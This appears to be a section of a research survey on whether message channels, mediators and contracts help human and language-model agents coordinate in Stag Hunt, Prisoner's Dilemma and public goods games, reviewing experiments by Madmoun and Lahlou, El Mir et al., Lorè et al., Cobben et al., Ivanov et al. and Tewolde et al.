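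In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had people play in pairs without messages, with messages from one player, or with messages from both. In one type of game, one strategy was less risky than the other, as hare is in the Stag Hunt. Play in this game consistently reached the equilibrium that was better for both players when both could send messages, but not when only one could. A likely reason is that each player needs reassurance about what the other will do. Two-way messages can reassure both, but a lone sender hears nothing and has to guess whether the listener trusts the message.

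But two-way messages can work less well than one-way messages. In the second type of game, which also offered a cooperative strategy, one-way messages led to more play of the best equilibrium, while two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures. The same economists had found in 1989 that one-way messages worked better than two-way ones in games like the choice between the opera and the prize fight, where two speakers may name different outings. So if a channel fails to help, the experimenter may have opened the wrong kind.

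These experiments did not quite test Aumann's objection, which was that a player who intends to hunt hare also wants the other to hunt stag. In the game that Cooper and colleagues studied, a player who chose the safe strategy earned the same whatever the partner did, and so had nothing to gain from lying. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 2001) compared a game of this type with one like Aumann's. Messages moved play towards the better equilibrium, but less effectively in the game like Aumann's, as he had predicted. Other economists have called the result inconclusive.

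Farrell argued that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses an action before a message, because the message can then only serve to influence the other player. If the message comes first, he argued, the speaker can still decide to keep its word. Charness tested this by varying the order in a Stag Hunt while keeping Aumann's payoffs fixed. Pairs coordinated better when the sender chose the message before the action.

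### Why talk also helps in social dilemmas

Messages help people in social dilemmas as well as in coordination games, which makes recovery after adding a message channel weaker evidence of a coordination failure. Isaac and Walker (1988) found communication very effective in a public goods experiment. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that discussion raised cooperation by 40 percentage points or more on average. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found an average effect of about one standard deviation. The effect was more than twice as large for face-to-face discussion as for written messages, which are the only kind most AI agents exchange.

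One explanation is that people dislike breaking promises. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested this with a game in which the first player can take a safe $5 for each player or trust the second. If trusted, the second player can keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives the first player $12 five times in six. A selfish second player would keep the $14, so the first player should not trust them. When second players could write a note beforehand, many promised to roll, and both trusting and rolling became more common.

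Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt, arguing that people feel bad about letting others down and that a promise raises the other person's expectations. But people might also care about keeping their word. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the two explanations by switching some partners after they had exchanged messages. A switched player's new partner had received a promise from someone else, so the partner's expectations were just as high, but the player had promised them nothing. Players cooperated more when they had made the promise themselves, which suggests that the promise mattered apart from the expectations it raised.

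With either motive, messages are not cheap talk for the speaker, even if the rules of the game attach no payoff to them. Suppose that two players have promised each other to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, and that breaking the promise causes a player discomfort equivalent to losing *g* points. Defecting now yields 3 − *g* against a cooperator and 1 − *g* against a defector, while cooperating yields 2 and 0. If *g* is greater than 1, cooperating is better in both cases. The channel has then changed the players' effective payoffs, so recovery is weak evidence of whether their interests were compatible before they spoke.

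### A one-word channel for language models

Language models might keep promises because they learned to from human writing, or because their own earlier message is part of the text they continue. Neither possibility matters much in a Stag Hunt, because keeping a promise is already in each player's interest if the others keep theirs.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a four-player Stag Hunt with groups of four different models, all from 2024: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get nothing, while a hare hunter always gets 3. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile for a player who is at least 30% sure that all three others will do so. If the player thinks the others will choose independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must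 be at least about 67% likely to do so.

Without messages, the groups' cooperation rate was 0%. When each model could first broadcast a single word, it rose to 96.7%. The models quickly settled on "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" and "cooperate" were less effective, perhaps because they did not name an action.

The 96.7% figure comes from a revised version of the paper, and *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, a follow-up by El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), also cites it. An earlier version gave 48.3%, as does the abstract that Madmoun and Lahlou published in March 2026. The higher number is almost certainly right. For groups made up of two pairs, each pair from a single model family, the earlier version listed the cooperation rate with messages as 50% in one place and 100% in another. It also gave these groups an average payoff of exactly 30 points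 over three rounds with no variation, which is possible only if all four players hunt stag every time. Each lower rate is half the higher one, which could happen if the calculation counted the message stage as a second opportunity to hunt stag.

These paired groups reached 52.2% cooperation without messages. Models from the same family may have similar habits that help them predict each other, so the size of a recovery depends partly on which models are in the group.

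The same models hunted stag almost every time once they could talk, so they were clearly capable of playing the game well. The payoffs also rule out a conflict of interest. But this was an easy test for cheap talk. A hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by misleading them, and Aumann's objection does not apply.

The conditions with and without messages also differed in more than the channel. In the message stage, the prompt told each model to send something that would help it coordinate with the others, and asked which word would convince them. The prompt without messages gave no such encouragement, and it stated that there would be ten rounds, although the experiment had three. To isolate the effect of the channel, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same advice and let only one of them send messages.

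El Mir and colleagues provide evidence that prompt wording strongly affects coordination. They had the same four models play the same five-round game under two prompts. When the prompt stated that every word was visible to everyone, all four players hunted stag in 70% of rounds. When it omitted this statement and the number of players, all four hunted stag in 100% of rounds, although they could see just as many messages.

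The difference was larger when each player saw messages from only some of the others. In a ring, where each player sees the words of its two neighbours, groups succeeded in 5% of rounds if the prompt disclosed the restriction and 100% if it did not. In a star, where the central player sees every word and the others see only the central player's, the rates were 0% and 80%. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that telling a model about hidden messages makes it treat the players who sent them as a risk. But the prompts that disclosed the restriction also told models to consider what unseen players might have said and asked whether it was safe to cooperate. These additions may have lowered the success rates as much as the disclosure did.

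### More contributions and lower payoffs

Madmoun and Lahlou also studied a ten-round public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and the common pot is multiplied by 1.6. Each token contributed leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off but raises the group's total by 0.6. After seeing the contributions, players can spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent takes 3 from the target.

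In the revised version of the paper, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Contributions alone cannot explain the loss, since each extra token contributed increases the group's total payoff. Both averages are below the 200 tokens each player would have received if nobody had contributed or punished.

The likely cause is punishment. If the percentages are shares of the 20-token endowment, contributions would have brought each player about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them. Punishment would then have reduced the average player's payoff by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. The models may have punished more readily after others broke an agreement, but we can't tell from the totals. An experimenter would call the result a recovery if the measure was contributions and a deterioration if it was payoffs.

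In a further test with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, all models from 2024, Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 4.0. Cooperation went from 0% without messages to 100% with them. With four players and a multiplier of 4.0, each contributed token returns exactly one token to the contributor, who loses nothing within a round and gives every other player a token as well. Full contribution and zero contribution are both equilibria of a single round. The higher multiplier had already removed the conflict of interest, so messages did not overcome one here, though Madmoun and Lahlou take the result as evidence that models need communication to overcome social dilemmas.

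The payoffs from this test are also puzzling. The groups without messages earned 192.1 tokens, close to the 200 that ten rounds without contributions would pay. The groups with messages earned only 480, although ten rounds of full contribution would pay 800. Heavy punishment or a shorter game could explain the gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the perfect coordination that Madmoun and Lahlou describe.

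Another experiment changed what the models expected without changing the final game. Before playing the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, some groups played a series of easier games, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the results. Groups that had played two short Prisoner's Dilemmas and a short public goods game averaged 153.6 tokens, compared with 211.7 for groups with no preparation. One DeepSeek agent cited the earlier dilemmas as its reason for defecting from the first round onward, even though the new game was longer and allowed punishment. Agents can therefore fail because of expectations they bring from elsewhere, so the description of the base game should include their history.

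### The same channel in four different games

An experimenter can learn more by adding the same channel to several games with different incentives. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) did this in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* with four small open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Pairs of agents running the same model played one of four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. The researchers described each game in six ways, such as a business rivalry or a friendship, and ran 100 matches for every combination, 19,200 in all.

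The agents chose between actions labelled A and B. In all four games, the joint payoff is highest when both players choose A, so A is the cooperative action. The first four columns of figures give a player's own payoff, and the last two show how often both players chose A.

| Game | Both choose A | B against A | A against B | Both choose B | Mutual A without messages | Mutual A with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
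| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| **Snowdrift** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 55.9% | 82.5% |
| **Harmony** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 57.5% | 83.4% |

In Harmony, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, so the players face neither a conflict of interest nor a coordination problem. Yet messages raised mutual cooperation by 26 percentage points in Harmony, compared with 27 points in the Stag Hunt. A researcher who tested only the Stag Hunt could easily have concluded that messages had fixed a coordination failure.

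Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched between A and B after every round. They did this even in Harmony, where alternating makes no sense, and often switched in step with their partners, so that both chose A in one round and B in the next. Messages stopped most of the alternation. The main result for Lorè and colleagues was that the rate of switching from one round to the next fell from 63.8% to 18.9% across all models and games.

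A model that alternates regardless of the payoffs has a competence failure, at least under that prompt. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat the action they last wrote, but did not vary how the prompt presented earlier rounds, swap the labels, or change the order in which the payoffs appeared.

The models differ sharply in how much messages changed their share of cooperative choices, shown here in percentage points.

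| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | +46.8 | +42.1 | +44.4 | +44.3 |
| **Granite 3.3 8B** | +27.3 | +31.0 | +28.5 | +31.8 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | +10.5 | +12.3 | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| **Falcon 3 7B** | +9.3 | +6.0 | −0.4 | +0.7 |

For Qwen and Granite, messages increased cooperation by similar amounts in every game, as one would expect if messages mainly stopped the alternation. With messages, Gemma and Falcon cooperated more in the two games where a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. They hardly changed in the Stag Hunt and Harmony, where they already chose A between 85% and 93% of the time and had little room to increase. This could explain why their results look like the reverse of the theoretical prediction.

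The Stag Hunt also required little confidence in the partner. With these payoffs, hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare when 5*p* ≥ 3*p* + (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the partner hunts stag. A player therefore has to be only 1/3 sure of its partner, compared with 7/8 in Aumann's version. Stag is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, so the low baseline in some models is more likely to reflect poor play than reasonable caution.

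The gains in the Prisoner's Dilemma also don't show that talk overcame a conflict of interest, because messages may simply have helped the agents reach an equilibrium in which both cooperate conditionally. The matches lasted ten rounds, but the agents were told only that play would continue for an undetermined number of rounds. Mutual conditional cooperation can then be an equilibrium, as in the repeated match from the first section. If an agent expects ten rounds on average, cooperating conditionally beats constant defection when the agent puts the probability that its partner is doing the same above 1/17.

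It is less clear what they could have said to achieve this. The prompt told agents not to disclose their actions or strategies in their messages, which ruled out the plain "I will choose A" studied in cheap-talk theory. It also reminded them that messages could increase their score. As in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, agents who were given the channel also received extra instructions.

Lorè and colleagues tested whether message content mattered. They took recorded matches, replaced the latest message and calculated how likely the model then was to switch actions between rounds. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered this probability by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Four irrelevant sentences, beginning with "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 points when they appeared to come from the partner. Qwen therefore responded to both the message's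 content and its apparent sender. For Falcon, the irrelevant sentences had about the same effect as the real message, lowering the probability by 4.8 points compared with 4.4 for the real message.

The check also gives some evidence on whether seeing its own messages makes a model switch less. Showing Qwen its own public message lowered the probability of switching by only 4.7 points, much less than showing it its partner's message did. Neither message had much immediate effect on Granite or Gemma. Granite's large improvement over whole matches probably came from earlier messages, the history they produced, or both. However, all these calculations measure switching, so a model that consistently defects would score as well as one that consistently cooperates.

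In another replay, Lorè and colleagues combined each possible last action by the partner with a message that either proposed the mutually beneficial outcome or announced that the partner would put its own score first. Compared with the cooperative message, the selfish one made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch if the partner had just cooperated, and 24.3 points less likely if the partner had just defected. So the models' responses to a message depended on the partner's last action. A channel opened after a run of defections may have a different effect from one opened at the start.

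The effect of messages also depended on how the game was described. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and increased it in five, all of them in versions about friends or colleagues. For example, messages made Gemma switch more often in the Stag Hunt when the prompt presented its partner as a friend or colleague, although the payoffs were the same.

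### What false messages do to recovery

In these experiments, any player could lie, but none had been designed to. El Mir and colleagues replaced one of the four players in their Stag Hunt with a simple program that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. The other three players were language models that could see everyone's past messages and actions but were not told about the substitution.

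Without the liar, all four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds. With it, they never did, because the liar always hunted hare and the stag hunt requires all four players. The other three players' choices are more informative: they hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second. With two liars, the rate for the remaining two models fell from 100% to 23%.

Once a player knows that one of the others will hunt hare, hunting stag earns 0 points and hunting hare earns 3, so the models that stopped hunting stag were right to do so. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal and averaged 2.42 points per round. Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting stag and averaged 0.45. Their persistence was closer to a competence failure than to stubborn cooperation. In the fifth round of one match, for example, Qwen noted that a player had hunted hare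 throughout, but took the repeated cooperative words as a sign of growing trust.

These tendencies also depended partly on the group a model played in. In one set of groups, GPT-4o hunted hare from the first round in 8 of 13 matches, before anyone had betrayed it. In larger groups with a different mix of models, it usually did not switch to hare permanently. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, switched permanently after betrayal in all 17 of its matches in a four-player group, but in only 8 of 14 in a six-player group.

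A second kind of liar, which was harder to deal with, always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare half the time. If the other three players had kept hunting stag, they would have succeeded in half of all rounds and averaged 5 points, compared with 3 points from hunting hare. Instead, their rate of hunting stag fell from 97% to 48% over five rounds, the group succeeded only 12% of the time, and they averaged 2.37 points. For stag to be the better choice, each honest player needed to be about 77% sure that each of the other two would hunt it. The three honest players therefore failed to coordinate with each other, even though they could exchange messages.

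The liar averaged 2.64 points, 11% more than the players it misled, but it would have earned 3 by always hunting hare. Its deception was part of the experimental design and would not have benefited a self-interested player. In a game with Aumann's payoffs, where a hare hunter gains from others' trust, a self-interested player would have more reason to lie this way.

El Mir and colleagues had no comparison group without messages, so they could not tell whether a channel with a liar is worse than no channel. But their results show how a false message can hide a recovery. Almost all the honest players responded to the channel by hunting stag in their first choice, yet someone who looked only at group success would have seen the coordination failure persist completely.

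*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) separated choices from results more systematically. The study used seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, in Stag Hunts where all players in a group ran the same model and reported their choices in turn. A program secretly reversed some players' choices, so the game carried out the opposite action and the other players saw that action. The models also wrote plausible reasons for the reversed choices.

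Liu and colleagues tested groups of five models that needed at least three stag hunters to succeed. When the number of players whose actions were reversed rose from one to four, the success rate fell from 97% to 12%. Before the reversal, however, at least three players had chosen to hunt stag 97% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second, so most of the drop in success came directly from reversing the actions.

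## Correlation devices and mediators in experiments

A correlation device only recommends actions, so self-interested players follow it only if they already have an incentive to. A delegation mediator changes those incentives by acting on the players' behalf.

If self-interested players cooperate more after receiving advice, the game must already have had a more cooperative equilibrium, either Nash or correlated. A mediator, by contrast, may have created the equilibrium in which players cooperate through it. Experiments with people fit this account of advice well, but language models in one benchmark also followed advice that a self-interested player would have ignored.

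### When people follow recommendations

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had people play Chicken after a third party privately recommended an action to each player. The players knew the probabilities the third party used to draw its recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich compared four types of probability distribution with a control group that received no recommendations. The table illustrates the four types using the Chicken payoffs from the second section, not those from the experiment.

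| Recommendations | Both yield | One yields, one dares | Both dare | Joint payoff | Does obeying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| **Nash** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| **Bad** | 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 8.1 | Yes |
| **Very good** | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 11.4 | No |

The bad recommendations sometimes send both drivers into a crash, yet neither driver gains by disobeying alone. When a driver is told to dare, the probability that the other has been told to yield is 9/11, which makes daring worth the risk. A driver told to yield knows that the other has been told to dare, so yielding avoids a crash. The very good recommendations would earn the drivers more than any equilibrium if both obeyed, but a driver told to yield does better by daring, because the probability that the other will yield too is 8/9.

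Without recommendations, people played close to the mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. They followed recommendations only if these formed a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the Nash equilibria. As the theory predicts, they did not follow high-paying recommendations that gave them a reason to deviate. They also rejected low-paying recommendations, although following them would have been an equilibrium.

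The choice of advice therefore matters in a diagnostic test. An experimenter who advised both drivers to yield every time would probably see little change, even though better advice could have prevented crashes. If coordination failure persists after advice, the reason may be only that the advice was not worth following.

### Shared signals for learning agents

*Signal Instructed Coordination* (Chen et al., 2019) gave a team of reinforcement-learning agents a common signal, an idea from correlated equilibrium. The signal improved results in small matrix games and in a predator-prey game. The agents already shared a reward, so the signal could only help them match their actions.

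There is less evidence on advice to learning agents with conflicting interests. In 2023, Ivanov and colleagues were still suggesting that future work in multi-agent reinforcement learning study mediators that only recommend actions.

### Language models that take advice against their interest

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how advice affects language models. Their benchmark contains 1,535 short stories about AI risks, which GPT-5.1 wrote to match six two-player games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Two copies of the same model each read the story from one player's side and choose an action.

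Across 15 models, pairs reached the outcome with the highest joint payoff in 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas, 57% of Stag Hunts and 77% of Chicken scenarios. Cobben and colleagues then tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, with one of five mechanisms added to the prompt. They call one mechanism a mediator, but it only gives both players private, correlated recommendations, so it is an adviser.

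The adviser helped more than any other mechanism. Without a mechanism, the six models reached the best joint outcome in 62% of scenarios, and with the adviser they reached it in 93%. The improvement cannot have come only from games where following good advice is in each player's own interest. Prisoner's Dilemmas make up 490 of the 1,535 scenarios, so perfect play in all the other games would have raised the rate to only 68%. If the averages count every scenario equally, the models must have cooperated in roughly three quarters of the Prisoner's Dilemmas or more.

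A second measure supports the same conclusion. The share of outcomes that were Nash equilibria of the original game fell from 44% to 42%. The share would have been 43% if the models had cooperated in every Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken scenario and coordinated perfectly in the rest. The models seem to have chosen the best joint outcome in almost every scenario, even when a player could gain by deviating from it.

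Advice therefore did not distinguish coordination failures from conflicts of interest in these models. The models may defer to a trusted third party because developers train them to follow instructions. They may also have responded to more than the payoffs that GPT-5.1 assigned to the characters. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average. The prompts also asked models to recommend an action on behalf of someone in the story, and one of the four wordings for each mechanism had a heavy moral tone.

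The bad recommendations from Duffy and Feltovich's experiment would be a useful control. The human participants ignored them, so a model that followed them would probably be deferring to the adviser instead of checking whether the advice would benefit it.

In Chicken, two of the other mechanisms made outcomes worse. When messages told models that the other side would swerve, the models often drove straight, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26%. Driving straight is the best reply to a driver who swerves, but both copies had been told that the other would swerve. A correlation device avoids this problem because a driver it tells to yield can't be certain what the other will do.

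Crashes rose further, to 38%, when the prompt described a binding contract. An enforced contract to swerve would have made these crashes impossible, so the prompt must have described a commitment that the game did not impose. The prompts that described penalties or side payments raise a similar problem. A large enough penalty makes cooperation an equilibrium of the new game, even if it was not one in the original. Models that cooperated under these prompts may therefore have been playing an equilibrium, although Cobben and colleagues treat the drop in equilibrium play as a sign that models deviated from equilibrium in order to cooperate.

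### How to train a delegate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma an experimenter can write the mediator's plan by hand, but in longer games the best plan may be unknown. Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained the mediator by reinforcement learning alongside the agents.

At the start of a round, each agent chooses to act for itself or delegate to the mediator. The agents that delegate form a coalition, and the mediator chooses an action for each member. It can follow a different policy for each possible coalition. Each agent learns only from its own experience and reward. The agents do not share network parameters, because if they did, an agent's opponents would copy any attempt it made to exploit them.

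In the simplest version, the mediator's reward is the sum of its coalition members' rewards. Ivanov and colleagues call this mediator naive because it ignores whether agents want to join. It might lower one member's reward to raise the group's total, or cooperate so generously that an agent does better by staying out of the coalition.

To prevent this, they add two constraints. Let *V*ᵢ(*C*) be agent *i*'s expected total reward when the agents in coalition *C* have delegated.

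- An agent inside the coalition should expect at least as much as it would get by leaving: *V*ᵢ(*C*) ≥ *V*ᵢ(*C* without *i*).
- An agent outside the coalition should expect no more than it would get by joining: *V*ᵢ(*C* with *i*) ≥ *V*ᵢ(*C*).

Both conditions need to hold only on average over the coalitions that might form, because agents decide whether to delegate before they know who else will. The mediator can always meet them by doing what the agents would have done themselves, but this does not improve the outcome.

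During training, the constraints turn into weights on the agents' rewards. When the mediator learns how to act for agent *i*, it maximises

Σ *r*ⱼ (members) + λᵢ*r*ᵢ − Σ ηⱼ*r*ⱼ (outsiders).

The first sum is the coalition's total reward. The weight λᵢ rises when agent *i* would do better by leaving, which makes the mediator give that agent's reward more priority. The weight ηⱼ rises when an outsider *j* gains by staying out, which makes the mediator cooperate less often while the coalition is incomplete. Setting the weights requires an estimate of what each agent would have earned in a coalition that did not form, so a second network predicts the rewards of all agents, inside and outside, for any coalition.

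This is reward mixing, but only in the mediator's objective. The agents keep their own rewards throughout, so if they delegate, it is because they have learned that delegating increases their own reward.

### Learned mediators in social dilemmas

Ivanov and colleagues first used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent received 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 7 and the other lost 5. Without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With the naive mediator, both agents delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate 98% of the time when both had delegated and about 1% of the time when only one had. It needed no constraints, because defecting on behalf of a lone delegator also maximises that delegator's reward.

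A game with three players is harder. Suppose each player can contribute one unit to a pot, which is doubled and split equally. If two players delegate, the naive mediator contributes for both, because each gets back 4/3, a gain of 1/3. The third player gets 4/3 without contributing. If it also delegated, its net gain would be only 1, so it stays out.

The constrained mediator solves this by contributing only 75% of the time when two players delegate. The outsider's expected reward is then 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. In training, the mediator came close, contributing 77% of the time when two players delegated and almost always when three did. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0, when nobody contributes, to 1, when everyone does.

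| Players and multiplier | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 players, multiplier 2** | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| **10 players, multiplier 2** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| **25 players, multiplier 5** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The naive mediator's collapse in the larger groups has a different cause from the free-riding among three players. With 10 or 25 players, each contributed unit returns only 0.2 to every player, so a coalition gains by contributing only if it has at least six members. On average, about two agents delegated in the group of 10 and three in the group of 25. An agent that expects so few others to join gains nothing by joining. The mediator had turned a pure conflict of interest into something closer to a Stag Hunt, and the agents failed to coordinate on delegating.

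The mediator can also fail because one of the players won't accept its plan. In an asymmetric version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player had an extra action that gave the first player 5 and the second player nothing. The naive mediator chose this action for the second player because it maximised the total payoff, and the second player almost never delegated. The constrained mediator chose it roughly 40% of the time and mutual cooperation the other 60%. Both players then delegated at least 98% of the time and together earned about 4.35. This is close to 4.5, which Ivanov and colleagues calculate is the most a mediator can achieve without driving the second player away.

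The length of delegation also affects rewards. In a ten-round public goods game with three players, rewards under the constrained mediator reached 0.48 of the maximum when agents could change their decision to delegate every round, and 0.99 when they had to decide once for the whole game. Even the naive mediator reached 0.96 when agents decided only once. A long commitment lets an agent accept a lower reward in one round in exchange for later gains, and it stops agents from leaving the coalition when they would gain from free-riding.

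All these games contain a conflict of interest, and the agents overcame most of it without any change to their rewards. If they had kept defecting, the cause could have been a bad plan, a commitment that was too short, or a coordination failure over who delegates.

### Mediators chosen by language models

Tewolde and colleagues left cheap talk and recommended actions out of their benchmark because neither can resolve a single-round social dilemma. They instead tested delegation, which they believe nobody had tried with language models. Their benchmark used six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without it.

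The agents had to design their own mediators. Each proposed a rule stating which action the mediator would take for the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many did. They then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the game used the winning proposal, with ties broken at random. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and two less familiar dilemmas. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides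 whether to share the returns. The second player always earns more by keeping them.

On a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.072 without any mechanism, 0.695 with mediation and 0.801 with contracts, which let players agree on payments to each other. Converting each game's average payoffs to the same scale gives the following breakdown.

| Game | No mechanism | Mediation | Contracts |
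|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| **Traveller's dilemma** | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| **Trust game** | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| **Public goods, three players** | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The small amount of cooperation without a mechanism came largely from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which chose the cooperative action about half the time in the two-player games.

Mediation did about as well as contracts except in the public goods game. One likely reason is that a mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates fails if any of the three players refuses to delegate. Agents also designed worse mediators for this game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game.

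Not all agents used a good mediator when they had one. With mediation, Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini averaged between 0.76 and 0.87, but Qwen averaged 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.24. Tewolde and colleagues found that Qwen and GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. In some cases GPT-4o recognised that delegating was the dominant choice but still picked its action at random to "stay unpredictable". This is a competence failure, because an agent that wants the most points and knows which action secures them has no reason to randomise.

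Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the agents that earned most. The average payoff in the resulting population was nearly 1 with mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. So most of the failures that persisted under mediation came from agents whose share would shrink in such a population, not from any lasting advantage to refusing.

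### Contracts as a change to the game

A contract changes incentives more directly than a mediator because it changes the payoffs of the original actions. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that anyone who defects will give the other 2 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

**Prisoner's Dilemma with a contract**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
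| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperation dominant. The contract does not add or remove points overall, and neither player makes a payment if both cooperate.

The same kind of contract helps in the Stag Hunt, where the players could agree that a lone hare hunter will compensate the partner. With a payment of *t* points, hunting stag is worthwhile if the other player will do the same with probability at least (7 − *t*)/8. A payment of 3 lowers this threshold from 7/8 to 1/2, and a payment above 7 makes hunting stag dominant. As with a mediator, recovery would look the same in both games.

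In the benchmark, the models were good at writing contracts. Cooperation became at least weakly dominant under 81% of the contracts they proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% of those for the public goods game. Once a contract was in force, choosing an action required little reasoning, which may explain why weaker models did better with contracts than with mediators.

Because contracts move points between players, an agent's own score no longer shows how much it cooperated. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. The payments cancel out across the group, so the group's average is a safer measure of cooperation.

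### Why defection can persist under any mechanism

Mediators and contracts work only if players use them, and each player's reason for doing so depends on the others. A contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it, so a player who expects another to reject it gains nothing by accepting. Both can then keep defecting without either making a mistake. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium when players have a mediator, play repeatedly, or can see how their partners have treated others. In the last case, a player gains nothing by cooperating if the others will defect regardless of what they see.

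Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all their mechanisms. If agents still defect after an experimenter adds a mediator, they may not understand it, may distrust it, or may each expect the others to refuse it. An experimenter can narrow down the cause by recording separately whether each agent proposed a workable rule, approved one, delegated to the mediator or accepted the contract, and then acted sensibly. A contract helps most in interpreting the final action, because once agents have accepted a contract that makes cooperation strictly dominant, doubts about the others can no longer justify defecting.

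### The Stag Hunt as a check

Tewolde and colleagues also tested their mechanisms on a Stag Hunt, in which hunting stag together earned each player 5 points. Without a mechanism, the agents averaged 3.67 points. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often missed the better equilibrium, averaging 3.25 and 3.42, although neither could gain by abandoning a partner who hunted stag. Cobben and colleagues got a similar result for GPT-5.2 when they presented games as stories, with pairs reaching the better equilibrium in only 31% of Stag Hunts. GPT-4o reached it in 72% of them, so its difficulty seems to depend more on how the game is presented.

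Mediation raised the average to 4.71, with GPT-5.2 at 4.53 and GPT-4o at 4.61. Both models could evidently play the game well when the mediator removed the risk of hunting stag alone. Contracts raised the average only to 4.33 and left GPT-4o and Qwen at about 3.5. Contracts change the incentives more powerfully than mediation does, but they worked less well here, perhaps because they add complexity to a game in which the agents needed only a reason to trust each other.

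Reputation separated the two kinds of failure much better than mediation did. With reputation, agents met a new partner each round and could see that partner's recent play. They averaged 4.96 out of 5 in the Stag Hunt but scored only 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1 in the social dilemmas. When they could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved, the figures were 4.89 and 0.23. Although reputation can in theory sustain cooperation in both settings, these agents used it readily when cooperation was already in their interest and much less when it had to deter free-riding.

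## A message channel crossed with a shared reward among negotiating learners

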